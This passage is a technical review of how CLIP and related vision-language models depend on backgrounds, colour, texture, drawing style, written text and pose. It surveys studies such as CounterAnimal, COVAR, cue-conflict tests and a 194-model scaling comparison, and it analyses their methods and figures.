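*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduces a method for examining errors one at a time, instead of comparing groups, to find which part of the picture CLIP relied on. The method, called cluster-based concept importance, needs no training.

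1. A Vision Transformer computes an embedding for each patch of the picture, 14 × 14 of them in the case of ViT-B/16. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts these embeddings into seven clusters. One cluster might cover an animal's body and another the water around it.
2. The encoder gathers information from the patches through attention, a set of weights that determine how much each patch contributes. To block cluster k, the method sets the attention values of its patches to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. No pixels change, so there is no grey or black area to confuse the encoder.
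3. The method recomputes the affinity with the prompt. If s is the original affinity and s_k the affinity with cluster k blocked, the importance of the cluster is the fall in score, divided by the sum of the falls for all the clusters:

Δs_k = s − s_k  w_k = Δs_k / Σ_j Δs_j

In an invented example with three clusters, blocking the animal lowers the affinity by 0.06, blocking the water lowers it by 0.03 and blocking the sky lowers it by 0.01. The clusters' weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Colouring each cluster by its weight gives a map of the regions that support the prediction.

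To check the maps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels the maps ranked most important with noise, a few at a time, and measured how quickly CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell. Accuracy fell faster with these maps than with any other method they compared, which suggests that the maps find regions CLIP uses.

They then applied the method to the mistakes of a CLIP ViT-B/16. For each mistake, they computed a map for the class CLIP wrongly predicted and used a segmentation model to separate foreground from background. An error counted as background-driven if the map overlapped mainly with the background. For the remaining errors, they used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

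CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background-driven share was almost the same in both groups, at 6.23% and 7.26%, while confusion between similar classes made up 60.4%. These must be shares of the errors, not of all photographs, because 60.4% is more than the total error rate in either group. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. This 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in error rates.

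Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal is a poor measure of how much CLIP relies on the background, because its correct answers can depend on the background too. For example, CLIP correctly identified one water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, mainly from the surrounding water.

### COVAR: the same object on 20 backgrounds

Agarwal and colleagues built a dataset, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes, including animals, vehicles, furniture and food. They then used an image-editing model, Emu2, to place each object on 20 backgrounds, including a railway track, a living room, a desert and a calm ocean. They told the model to change only the background. This produced 33,000 pictures from 1,650 originals.

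CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on these pictures than on the originals. Its accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. For most of the classes where this model depended strongly on the background, other CLIP models did too.

Some of the wrong answers clearly match the new scene. "Bullet train" and "freight car" were among the most frequent predictions for pictures with a railway track, although neither is one of the 33 classes. Other frequent predictions are weaker evidence. For example, "Arabian camel" was the top prediction for desert pictures, but some of those pictures do show camels.

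Agarwal and colleagues also made versions with a smaller object by extending the scene around it. The table compares both sets with CounterAnimal. The last column is the error rate multiplied by the background-driven share.

| Pictures | Error rate | Background-driven share of errors | Background-driven errors per 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterAnimal, easy | 32.1% | 6.23% | 2.0 |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 46.6% | 7.26% | 3.4 |
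| COVAR, new backgrounds | 47.8% | 15.6% | 7.5 |
| COVAR, new backgrounds and smaller objects | 75.0% | 33.9% | 25.4 |

Backgrounds cause far more errors when the object is small. CLIP makes a background-driven error on about a quarter of pictures in which the object takes up little of the frame. In one example, it recognised an elephant on a railway track but called it a freight car when the elephant was smaller. CounterAnimal contains few pictures of this kind, because Wang and colleagues discarded photographs in which the animal did not fill most of the frame.

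### Why a large drop can go with few background-driven errors

In COVAR, only the background was supposed to change, and accuracy fell by almost 24 points. Yet only 15.6% of the errors count as background-driven, compared with 9.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. If the 9.1% share also applies to the original pictures of these 33 classes, background-driven errors rose by only about 5 per 100 pictures, which leaves most of the drop unexplained.

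Much of the contradiction probably arises because the method explains the score of the predicted class, while the error depends on the margin between two classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image shows a jaguar standing in tall grass. The animal contributes 0.21 to the affinity with "jaguar" and 0.20 to the affinity with "cheetah", while the grass contributes 0.03 and 0.06. CLIP predicts "cheetah", by 0.26 to 0.24. Over three quarters of the winning score comes from the animal, so the error would count as a confusion between similar classes. But without the grass, "jaguar" would win by 0.21 to 0.20.

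Such close decisions seem to be common. Wang and colleagues report that, on the hard photographs in CounterAnimal, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 ranks the right class first only 56.6% of the time but has it in its top five 88.2% of the time. A small contribution from the background could often change the order.

Waterbirds allows a more direct check, because the pasted birds show that changing the background alone causes many errors there. In the 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of the importance in their maps fell on the background in misclassified Waterbirds pictures. The average was only 16%, which they present as a success because a competing method gave 4%. It also shows that the background can cause errors even when most of the map's importance lies on the bird. The background-driven share is therefore better read as the share of errors where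 the background dominates the map than as the share it causes.

The way the method assigns errors may lower the count further. It measures overlap as the area that the map and the mask share, divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an object fills 20 of the 196 patches, and the important region is those 20 plus 40 background patches. The overlap is 20/60, or 0.33, with the object and 40/196, or 0.20, with the background. The error then counts as foreground-driven, although two thirds of the important region is background.

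The foreground masks also include other prominent objects, such as a bucket next to an animal. These are non-core features too, but errors they cause are not counted as background-driven. The two versions of the paper also differ on where the method blocks attention. In the main text of 2025, it does so in every layer of the encoder, but in the supplement, only in the last block. If the supplement is right, the patches have already exchanged information by then, so those on the animal may carry traces of the background that the method cannot remove.

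The drop of 23.78 points may overstate the effect of the background, because Emu2 generates a new picture and may change the object slightly. Agarwal and colleagues asked 41 people how well the edited pictures preserved the main object, and the average rating was 4.86 out of 5. That rules out gross damage, but people might not notice the loss of a detail that separates an alligator lizard from a similar species. Such a loss would cause confusion between similar classes, which is the most common kind of error in the results. Having Emu2 redraw each object on its usual background would show how much the editing itself lowers accuracy, much as Sahoo and colleagues' swaps between similar backgrounds did for Waterbirds.

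Many of COVAR's scenes are also very unlikely, such as a shark in a living room, so its average is a poor guide to how often CLIP fails in ordinary use. The supplement includes a test on real photographs from NICO, the predecessor of NICO++. CLIP classified 88.4% of them correctly. Accuracy was notably lower for only a few classes, such as cars in water, some of which CLIP took for ships.

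## Do colour, texture, style and written text have the same effect?

Unlike the background, colour, texture and drawing style belong to the object itself, so changing them changes the evidence for the class as well as the evidence around the object. The effects differ by feature. For instance, CLIP does badly on fruit in odd colours but does far better on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet. We can't rank the features by how much changing them reduces performance, because the tests used different CLIP models and pictures.

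### Fruit in unusual colours

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, tested the effect of colour on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. They combined each name with nine colours to make 333 phrases, such as "green apple" and "purple lemon". They then collected 20 web pictures for each phrase and removed the irrelevant ones by hand. A zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder got 81.02% of the ordinary test pictures right, but only 51.25% of the colour variants. Some of its mistakes follow the colour, such as leaning towards "lemon" when given a yellow aubergine.

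Gare and colleagues attribute the whole 30-point drop to colour, but their test doesn't isolate it. They paired every name with every colour, including the usual one, so the variants include yellow lemons as well as purple ones. Accuracy on the unusual colours alone may therefore be lower than 51.25%. But the variants also include sketches, drawings and artificially coloured pictures, which could cause errors for reasons other than the object's colour. Recolouring the ordinary test photographs and changing nothing else would isolate the effect of colour better.

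They also tried adding attributes, which are short descriptive words, to the prompts. Their method scores a large pool of these words against labelled pictures and keeps the ones that fit each class best. The attributes made CLIP better at recognising fruit but did not make it less sensitive to colour. Accuracy rose by 3.8 points to 55.09% on the colour variants and by 4.6 points to 85.63% on the ordinary pictures, so the gap between the two sets grew slightly, from 29.8 to 30.5 points.

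### The shape of one class with the texture of another

The standard test for texture uses cue-conflict images, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019. A style-transfer program combines the shape from one picture with the texture from another, producing, say, a boat with the surface of a chair. The classifier then has to choose among 16 classes. Its shape bias is

shape bias = answers naming the shape's class / answers naming either the shape's or the texture's class

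In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 96%. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik et al., 2024) measured the shape bias of several CLIP models, using 1,200 of these images and the prompt "a photo of a {class}." The table shows some of the results, with the last three columns calculated from the reported shape bias and accuracy.

| Model | Shape bias | Names the shape | Names the texture | Names neither |
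|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 21% | 15% | 58% | 27% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k | 45% | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336-pixel input | 61% | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 32% | 27% | 56% | 17% |
| EVA-CLIP g/14 | 66% | 57% | 30% | 13% |

CLIP's Vision Transformers classify images by shape more often than by texture, though much less consistently than people do. Training on captions can't fully explain this, since the CLIP ResNet-50 favours texture as strongly as the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning the large CLIP model on ImageNet cut its shape bias almost in half, but changing the wording of the prompt made little difference. For the standard ViT-L/14, the shape bias stayed between 60% and 61% whether Gavrikov and colleagues used the bare class name, the usual template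 or an average of 80 templates.

The fruit experiment used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, which relies heavily on surface appearance in this test. A Vision Transformer might lose less accuracy on purple lemons, but Gare and colleagues did not test one.

More recent work questions what cue-conflict images measure. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer favours texture because it spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape appears only once. The shape bias measured in people may also be too high, because they answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the objects. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the first objection by masking the texture outside the object. This raised the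 models' shape bias about as much as training on stylised pictures did, although the object itself had not changed.

The images can also be hard to recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to name the shape or the texture. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people's agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias ratio, because a model that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%.

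Their replacement test shows the model a clean shape or texture on its own and records how highly it ranks the right class among ImageNet's classes. Three CLIP Vision Transformers trained on LAION-2B showed a clear preference for shape in this test, but no consistent preference on the older cue-conflict images. These models used a linear classifier trained on ImageNet instead of text prompts, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot classification. The shapes and textures also come from different classes, such as clocks and hourglasses for shape and strawberries and brain coral for texture, so part of the preference could arise because the shape classes are easier.

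Another approach is to remove one kind of information and measure the remaining accuracy. Burgert and colleagues smoothed away texture with a filter and disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet kept 80% of its accuracy without the texture but only 28% after the shuffling, compared with 76% for people. Of the models they tested, those trained on images paired with text came closest to people's results.

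But shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by using hand-designed image features to estimate how much each change reduces the differences between classes. They then compared blurring with distortion at equal levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape. The networks were trained on ImageNet, so the result provides little direct evidence about CLIP, but it shows that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion.

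CLIP's Vision Transformers seem to use both shape and texture. A shape bias of 100% would not be ideal, since texture is a core feature for classes such as brain coral.

### Sketches, cartoons and tattoos

ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, tattoos and other renditions of only 200 of those classes, so it is an easier task. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 gets 63.4% on ImageNet's photographs and 42.3% on the sketches, a drop of 21 points. The same architecture trained on LAION-400M does about equally well on the photographs but gets 49.4% on the sketches, so the size of the drop depends considerably on the training data.

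CLIP may do well on sketches because it has seen very similar ones in training. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy rose from 35% on the sketches least like anything in its training data to as much as 69% on those with a duplicate. That correlation doesn't prove that the matches help, since a simple, typical drawing of a dog is probably both easier to recognise and more common on the web.

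So they removed the matches and trained CLIP again:

1. They started with about 200 million pictures from LAION and added ImageNet's training set.
2. For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, measuring similarity as the cosine between CLIP image embeddings.
3. They deleted every LAION picture that was more similar to the test picture than that. What remained was no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.
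4. They trained a new ViT-B/32 from scratch on the remaining pictures.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this removed 8.3 million pictures, about 4% of the total. For ImageNet-R, it removed 5.7 million.

| Training data | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet, nothing removed | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Without close matches to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
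| Without close matches to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on the sketches and 3.4 points on the renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that a model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on photographs as CLIP, would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP's advantage over such a model was therefore about 36 points before the removal and 31 points after it, a loss of roughly 15%.

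This rules out close matches as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that CLIP can handle a style absent from its training data. The procedure might delete a sketch of a dog because the test set contains a similar one, but leave many sketches of other animals and objects in the training data. CLIP could learn what sketches look like from those and combine this with what it has learned about dogs from photographs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise this possibility. They did not try to remove every sketch, partly because it is hard to define what counts as one. For example, an ordinary photograph that shows a small drawing on a mug might count.

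### Words in the picture

*From What to How* found that CLIP struggles with pictures that contain writing. The training task is a likely reason. Many pictures on the web contain words that also appear in the caption, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop sign. Training rewards the image encoder for picking up those words because they help it find the right caption.

Text written in an image can match the words in a zero-shot prompt. If someone writes "lemon" across a photograph of an apple, the picture contains part of the prompt "a photo of a lemon", and the score for that class should rise. Because a written class name favours one class over the others, it can easily change the prediction.

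Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested chat-style models, which pass the output of an image encoder to a language model that answers questions. They made 1,680 pictures by writing the name of one class over a photograph of another, in varied fonts, colours and angles, so that the word nearly filled the frame. People and models then chose which of 16 options best described the picture. Among answers that named either the object or the word, people chose the object 67.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 56.7% and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%. Small models chose the word more often. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the share of answers naming the object rose from 29.4% for the smallest model to 96.5% for the largest.

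These percentages don't apply to zero-shot CLIP, because the language model also influences the answer. In the same study, four models picked the requested one at least 96% of the time when prompts asked specifically for the object or for the text, but zero-shot CLIP can't follow such an instruction.

### Which features can be cut out of the picture?

The background and the animal occupy different parts of the picture, so a program can cover the background, crop it away or block the patches that contain it without removing the animal. However, masks can cause errors.

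Colour, texture and style occupy the same pixels as the object. Masking the yellow of an aubergine would remove the aubergine, and a sketch has no separate region for its style. Remedies for these features have to change the prompts, the embeddings or the training instead. The whole picture can be changed, for example to greyscale, but this would also remove the most obvious difference between a lemon and a lime. Gender is similarly hard to separate in CelebA's hair-colour task. Cropping the photograph to the hair would hide the face, but the length and cut of the hair might still indicate gender.

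Orientation is also a property of the object, and it affects CLIP's scores. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, filmed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and scored the pictures with CLIP ViT-B/32. The score for the right class was highest when the toy was side-on and lowest when it faced towards or away from the camera. Scores for other classes peaked near those low points, so the margin shrank as well. Part of this drop is reasonable, because a front view hides much of the animal's shape. But upside-down views of a 3D model also scored lower, which suggests that CLIP favours familiar positions. Three toys are a small sample, but the result supports the suspicion that pose, which masking the background can't correct for, accounts for some of the errors on CounterAnimal.

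Some features fall into both groups. In a cue-conflict image, the texture covers the object and the background, and a mask removes it only from the background. For written text, the effect of a mask depends on the word's position. A mask can hide a shop sign next to a dog without covering the dog, but masking a word that runs across the dog's body also hides part of the dog.

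## Where does the sensitivity come from, and does scale reduce it?

CLIP's training rewards it for encoding any context, such as snow, that helps to match a picture with its caption. Many captions for pictures of polar bears also contain "snow" or "Arctic", which strengthens the link between the animal and its background. The image encoder also seems to store an object and its background so that both add to the score. Larger models and better training data reduce the number of errors, but researchers disagree about whether these improvements make CLIP less dependent on context.

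### What pictures and captions share

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that, in an idealised form of CLIP's training, contrastive learning can recover the factors that a picture and its text share, even when those factors depend on each other. It recovers them as a block, so the embedding contains the shared information but need not have separate coordinates for, say, a bear and the snow around it. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) starts from the same account.

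In *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) prove that a model whose loss is close to the minimum aligns the features that pictures and texts share. In their example of a stop sign in front of a blue sky, the sign is a shared feature, but the sky is unique to the picture if the caption leaves it out.

The details that captions omit also matter. In the idealised setting of *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025), if captions describe only the features that stay the same between training and use, the learned embeddings depend on those features alone. In principle, training on captions that never mention backgrounds could therefore produce an encoder that ignores backgrounds.

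Real encoders probably also pick up some of the unmentioned context. Chen and colleagues assume that, given the shared features, the rest of the picture contains no more information about the caption. Once the encoder has recognised a polar bear, the snow doesn't help it find the caption "a polar bear". But if the bear is small or blurred, the snow makes that caption more likely, so using it lowers the loss.

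Captions also influence how much weight a model gives to objects compared with attributes such as colour. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) describes an experiment with artificial data in which every attribute affected the images but the captions mentioned only some of them. The more attributes the captions mentioned, the smaller the models' bias towards objects. A bias towards objects doesn't protect a model from the influence of context, because context can include other objects, such as the gymnast on a balance beam.

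### Words that occur together

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured how often words occur together in the captions of LAION-400M. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the probability that a caption contains both words, and p(a) and p(b) are the probabilities that it contains each one. Suppose "bear" appears in one caption in 1,000 and "snow" in one in 100. If the words were unrelated, one caption in 100,000 would contain both. If one in 10,000 actually contains both, the pair is ten times as common as expected and its PMI is log 10, or about 2.3. Dividing by the separate frequencies prevents a pair from scoring low merely because one of its words is rare.

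They then used an image generator, Flux.1-dev, to make 200,000 pictures, each meant to contain an ImageNet object and a second thing. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M was 14 points more accurate on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but this must be based on averages over many pictures, since the answer for a single picture is either right or wrong. It therefore doesn't mean that PMI predicts individual errors well.

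Some of the gap may come from the generator, which might draw unusual combinations less clearly. Qu and Xie found its pictures realistic even for rare pairs, and their second test avoids most of this problem. They pasted a small picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random position in real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was still 10 points lower for the pairs with the lowest PMI than for those with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.75.

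Words that occur together in captions usually refer to things that occur together in pictures, so we can't tell from these results which encoder is responsible. But the text encoder must play a part, because in Li and colleagues' removal study, the same masked pictures gave nearly opposite results when only the text changed from default prompts to concept descriptions.

*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that when a picture contains a lemon and an aubergine, and the prompts offer different colours for the lemon, CLIP tends to choose "purple". The word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow fruit, while "purple" matches the aubergine, which the prompt doesn't name. The paper proposes that CLIP treats the picture and the prompt as two "bags of concepts", without tracking which colour belongs to which object. The word "waterbird" could match a lake in the same way.

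### Object plus background

If an embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part, both parts contribute to every score. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this by pasting random objects onto random scenes to make 300,000 composites. For each one, they computed the embedding of the object alone, v_a, of the background alone, v_b, and of the composite, v_ab. Their linear additivity score is the cosine between the composite's embedding and the sum of the other two:

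S = ⟨v_ab, v_a + v_b⟩ / ‖v_a + v_b‖

A score of 1 means the composite's embedding points in the same direction as the sum. The table gives the averages for ViT-B/16 models.

| Model | Training data | Additivity score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures with text | 0.91 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 0.82 |
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet-21k, with labels | 0.75 |
| MAE | Pictures only | 0.73 |
| Supervised ViT | ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with labels | 0.72 |
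| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 0.66 |

If the sum were exact, the difference between the affinities for two prompts, t₁ and t₂, would be

A(x, t₁) − A(x, t₂) = [ ⟨v_a, t₁ − t₂⟩ + ⟨v_b, t₁ − t₂⟩ ] / ‖v_a + v_b‖

where t₁ and t₂ stand for the prompts' embeddings. The second term is the background's contribution. It is zero if the background matches both prompts equally well, so snow might make little difference between "polar bear" and "arctic fox" but a lot between "polar bear" and "brown bear". An additive embedding is therefore harmful only when the prompts differ in how well they match the background.

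Zaazou and Thomas suggest that strongly encoded backgrounds may explain background errors, and they use the additive structure in a pre-training method meant to make embeddings independent of the background. But the score alone is weak evidence that a model encodes the background. If the background had no effect, v_ab would equal v_a, and the score would be √((1 + c)/2), where c is the cosine between the object's and the background's embeddings. That score would be 0.82 for c = 0.35, a plausible value because Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural pictures occupy only a narrow cone. They don't report c or a score for mismatched backgrounds, either of which would make the comparison between models clearer.

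Another of their results supports the additive account better. As they averaged the embeddings of one object over a larger number of random backgrounds, the average became more similar to text naming the object and less similar to text naming backgrounds, as we would expect if the background parts were cancelling out.

A higher additivity score doesn't necessarily mean more errors. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of zero-shot ViT-B/16 models was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2.

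### Does learning from captions make a model more robust?

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether CLIP's training objective makes it more robust. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that the contrastive loss and detailed captions make CLIP more robust than supervised models, which are trained only on pictures and class labels. It responds to an earlier conclusion that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training pictures. Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, argue that the CLIP objective offers no additional robustness.

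Both groups study linear encoders and a simplified loss without the softmax. There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and each picture has one core and one spurious feature:

core feature: z_c = y + noise with standard deviation σ
spurious feature: z_s = μa + a little noise

The value a is also 1 or −1, and it equals y in a fraction p of the training data. For cows on grass, y determines the cow, a determines the grass and μ is the strength of the grass signal. In their main theorems, the captions reflect both features in full. After training, the model predicts y = 1 if the following sum is positive:

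(1 + σ²) z_c + μ(2p − 1) z_s

In contrastive training, the weight on the core feature, here the cow, grows with that feature's variance. Xue and colleagues explain that the model has to distinguish between captions of different cows, so features that vary within the class help reduce the loss. A supervised classifier only has to separate cows from other animals, and the consistent green of the grass is an easier signal for that.

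Xue and colleagues set μ = 1, so on average the spurious feature is no stronger than the core feature. Wang and colleagues assume μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2, so μ is at least 1.5 when σ = 1. The table shows how much this difference matters when σ = 1, p is close to 1 and the spurious feature has almost no noise. Its figures follow from the definitions above. Wang and colleagues' printed formula weights the spurious feature slightly differently, but it also gives an error rate of at least half at μ = 1.5.

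| Strength of spurious feature (μ) | Accuracy on matching background | Accuracy on mismatched background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Xue and colleagues) | 93% | 69% |
| 1.5 (lowest value allowed by Wang and colleagues) | 98% | 45% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 16% |

A classifier that used only the core feature would get 84% right on either background. The contrastive model therefore relies on the background even under Xue and colleagues' assumptions, though less than a supervised model does. They cite a bound of 33% for the supervised model's accuracy on mismatched backgrounds. This bound applies when the model has at least as many input dimensions as training examples and the spurious feature varies much less than the core feature.

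These results are compatible. Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that CLIP fails when the spurious feature is strong, but it doesn't cover supervised models, which might fail even more often on the same data.

Xue and colleagues describe a second mechanism that can overcome a strong spurious feature. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a supervised model can't separate trees from greenness. But pictures of wolves may have bare trees in the background, and if the captions mention those trees, a contrastive model can learn that trees aren't always green. In one of their examples, the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, and features appear at a third of their usual strength in other classes. Supervised accuracy is then at most 60%. The contrastive model reaches 100%, but by their formula it needs about 3,600 classes. Wang and colleagues' model has only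 two classes, so this mechanism can't operate there.

The captions have to be detailed, because captions that give only the class label provide no advantage over supervised training. In the two-class model with μ = 1, accuracy on mismatched backgrounds falls from 69% to 50% when the captions omit the variation between cows. In the model with many classes, accuracy is 100% if the captions mention other features often enough and at most 50% if they don't.

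The two groups ran their experiments under conditions that favour different answers. Xue and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits with red or blue backgrounds, where the colour matched the class 99.5% of the time. When simulated captions specified the exact digit, contrastive models classified digits on random backgrounds better than supervised models did. Specifying the exact shade of the background hardly mattered. They also used captioned photographs to train small networks on top of frozen encoders. On six shifted versions of ImageNet, the contrastive models did better than expected from their accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they were only about as accurate as the supervised models.

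Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ColoredCOCO, which has nine object classes on coloured backgrounds. In training, each class appeared on its own colour 80% of the time, and the test set used other colours. The contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over supervised fine-tuning, whether or not the captions named the background colour. But the captions were templates such as "a photo of <object label>", with no detail about the individual object. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts little benefit from such captions, so this experiment doesn't contradict it.

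Which set of assumptions applies depends on how detailed web captions are and how strong their spurious features are. Captions range from a bare name to a full description, so neither set fits all of CLIP's training data.

### Larger models on CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal compares CLIP's accuracy on animals against favourable ("easy") and unfavourable ("hard") backgrounds. Larger CLIP models lose less accuracy on the hard backgrounds. Among those trained on LAION-2B, the drop is 15.96 points for ViT-L/14 and 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14. The last column of the table is calculated from Wang and colleagues' accuracies.

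| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Hard error rate ÷ easy error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 | 1.9 |
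| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.77% | 80.55% | 10.22 | 2.1 |

The hard photographs roughly double the error rate for almost every model. Larger models and those trained on better data make fewer errors in both groups of photographs, so their accuracy drops less even if the relative effect of the background stays the same. Scale helps slightly more when measured by odds instead of error rates. The odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 2.4 for ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and by 2.1 for the larger ViT-bigG/14. Wang and colleagues also compared the models against a fitted trend to account for differences in overall accuracy, and still found that larger models and better data helped.

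A small drop is not always a good sign. The chat model MiniGPT-4 lost only 8.3 points, but it got 48.0% of the easy photographs right, even with only 20 labels to choose from.

Larger models also do better on other tests, to different degrees. *From What to How* reports that larger CLIP models are consistently better at separating real pictures of a class from misleading ones, but also from pictures of unrelated classes. Qu and Xie found that the gap between common and rare combinations was only slightly smaller for the much larger EVA01-g/14 (13.4 points) than for ViT-B/32 (14.8 points) when both had the same training data.

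### A comparison of 194 models

The largest study so far, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), reports less favourable results. It tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters on ImageNet, CelebA's hair-colour task (one non-core feature) and UrbanCars (two non-core features).

UrbanCars uses artificial pictures to test whether a model can tell city cars from country cars. Each picture shows a car and another object, such as a traffic light or a cow, pasted onto a background. The car, object and background can each be urban or rural, which gives eight groups, including city cars in the countryside next to a rural object. Sarridis and colleagues avoided naming the backgrounds by using prompts for types of car, with compact, sports and sedan for city cars and truck, jeep and pickup for country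 cars.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means no relationship.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of patches per picture | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

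ImageNet accuracy is a poor predictor of worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Two of the models score 83.0% and 83.1% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars are 31.2% and 86.4%.

Larger models often have better training data too, which could distort these correlations. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared 26 pairs of models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.63 points on average. Worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars, although on UrbanCars it rose in 12 pairs, fell in 13 and tied in one.

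The average fall on UrbanCars comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models. In their nine comparisons, the larger model did worse by an average of 14.9 points. In the other 17, between models trained with CLIP's method or a variant of it, the larger model did better by an average of 1.5 points. These averages are calculated from the individual results. The comparisons overlap, since a series of four model sizes gives six pairs, so they are weaker evidence than 26 independent tests.

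### Why the studies disagree about model size

Some of the same models appear in both studies. The table combines the results for four sizes trained on LAION-2B.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | CounterAnimal drop (points) | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 15.96 | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 12.61 | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.5% | 13.49 | 78.9% | 70.0% |
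| ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 10.61 | 87.6% | 78.4% |

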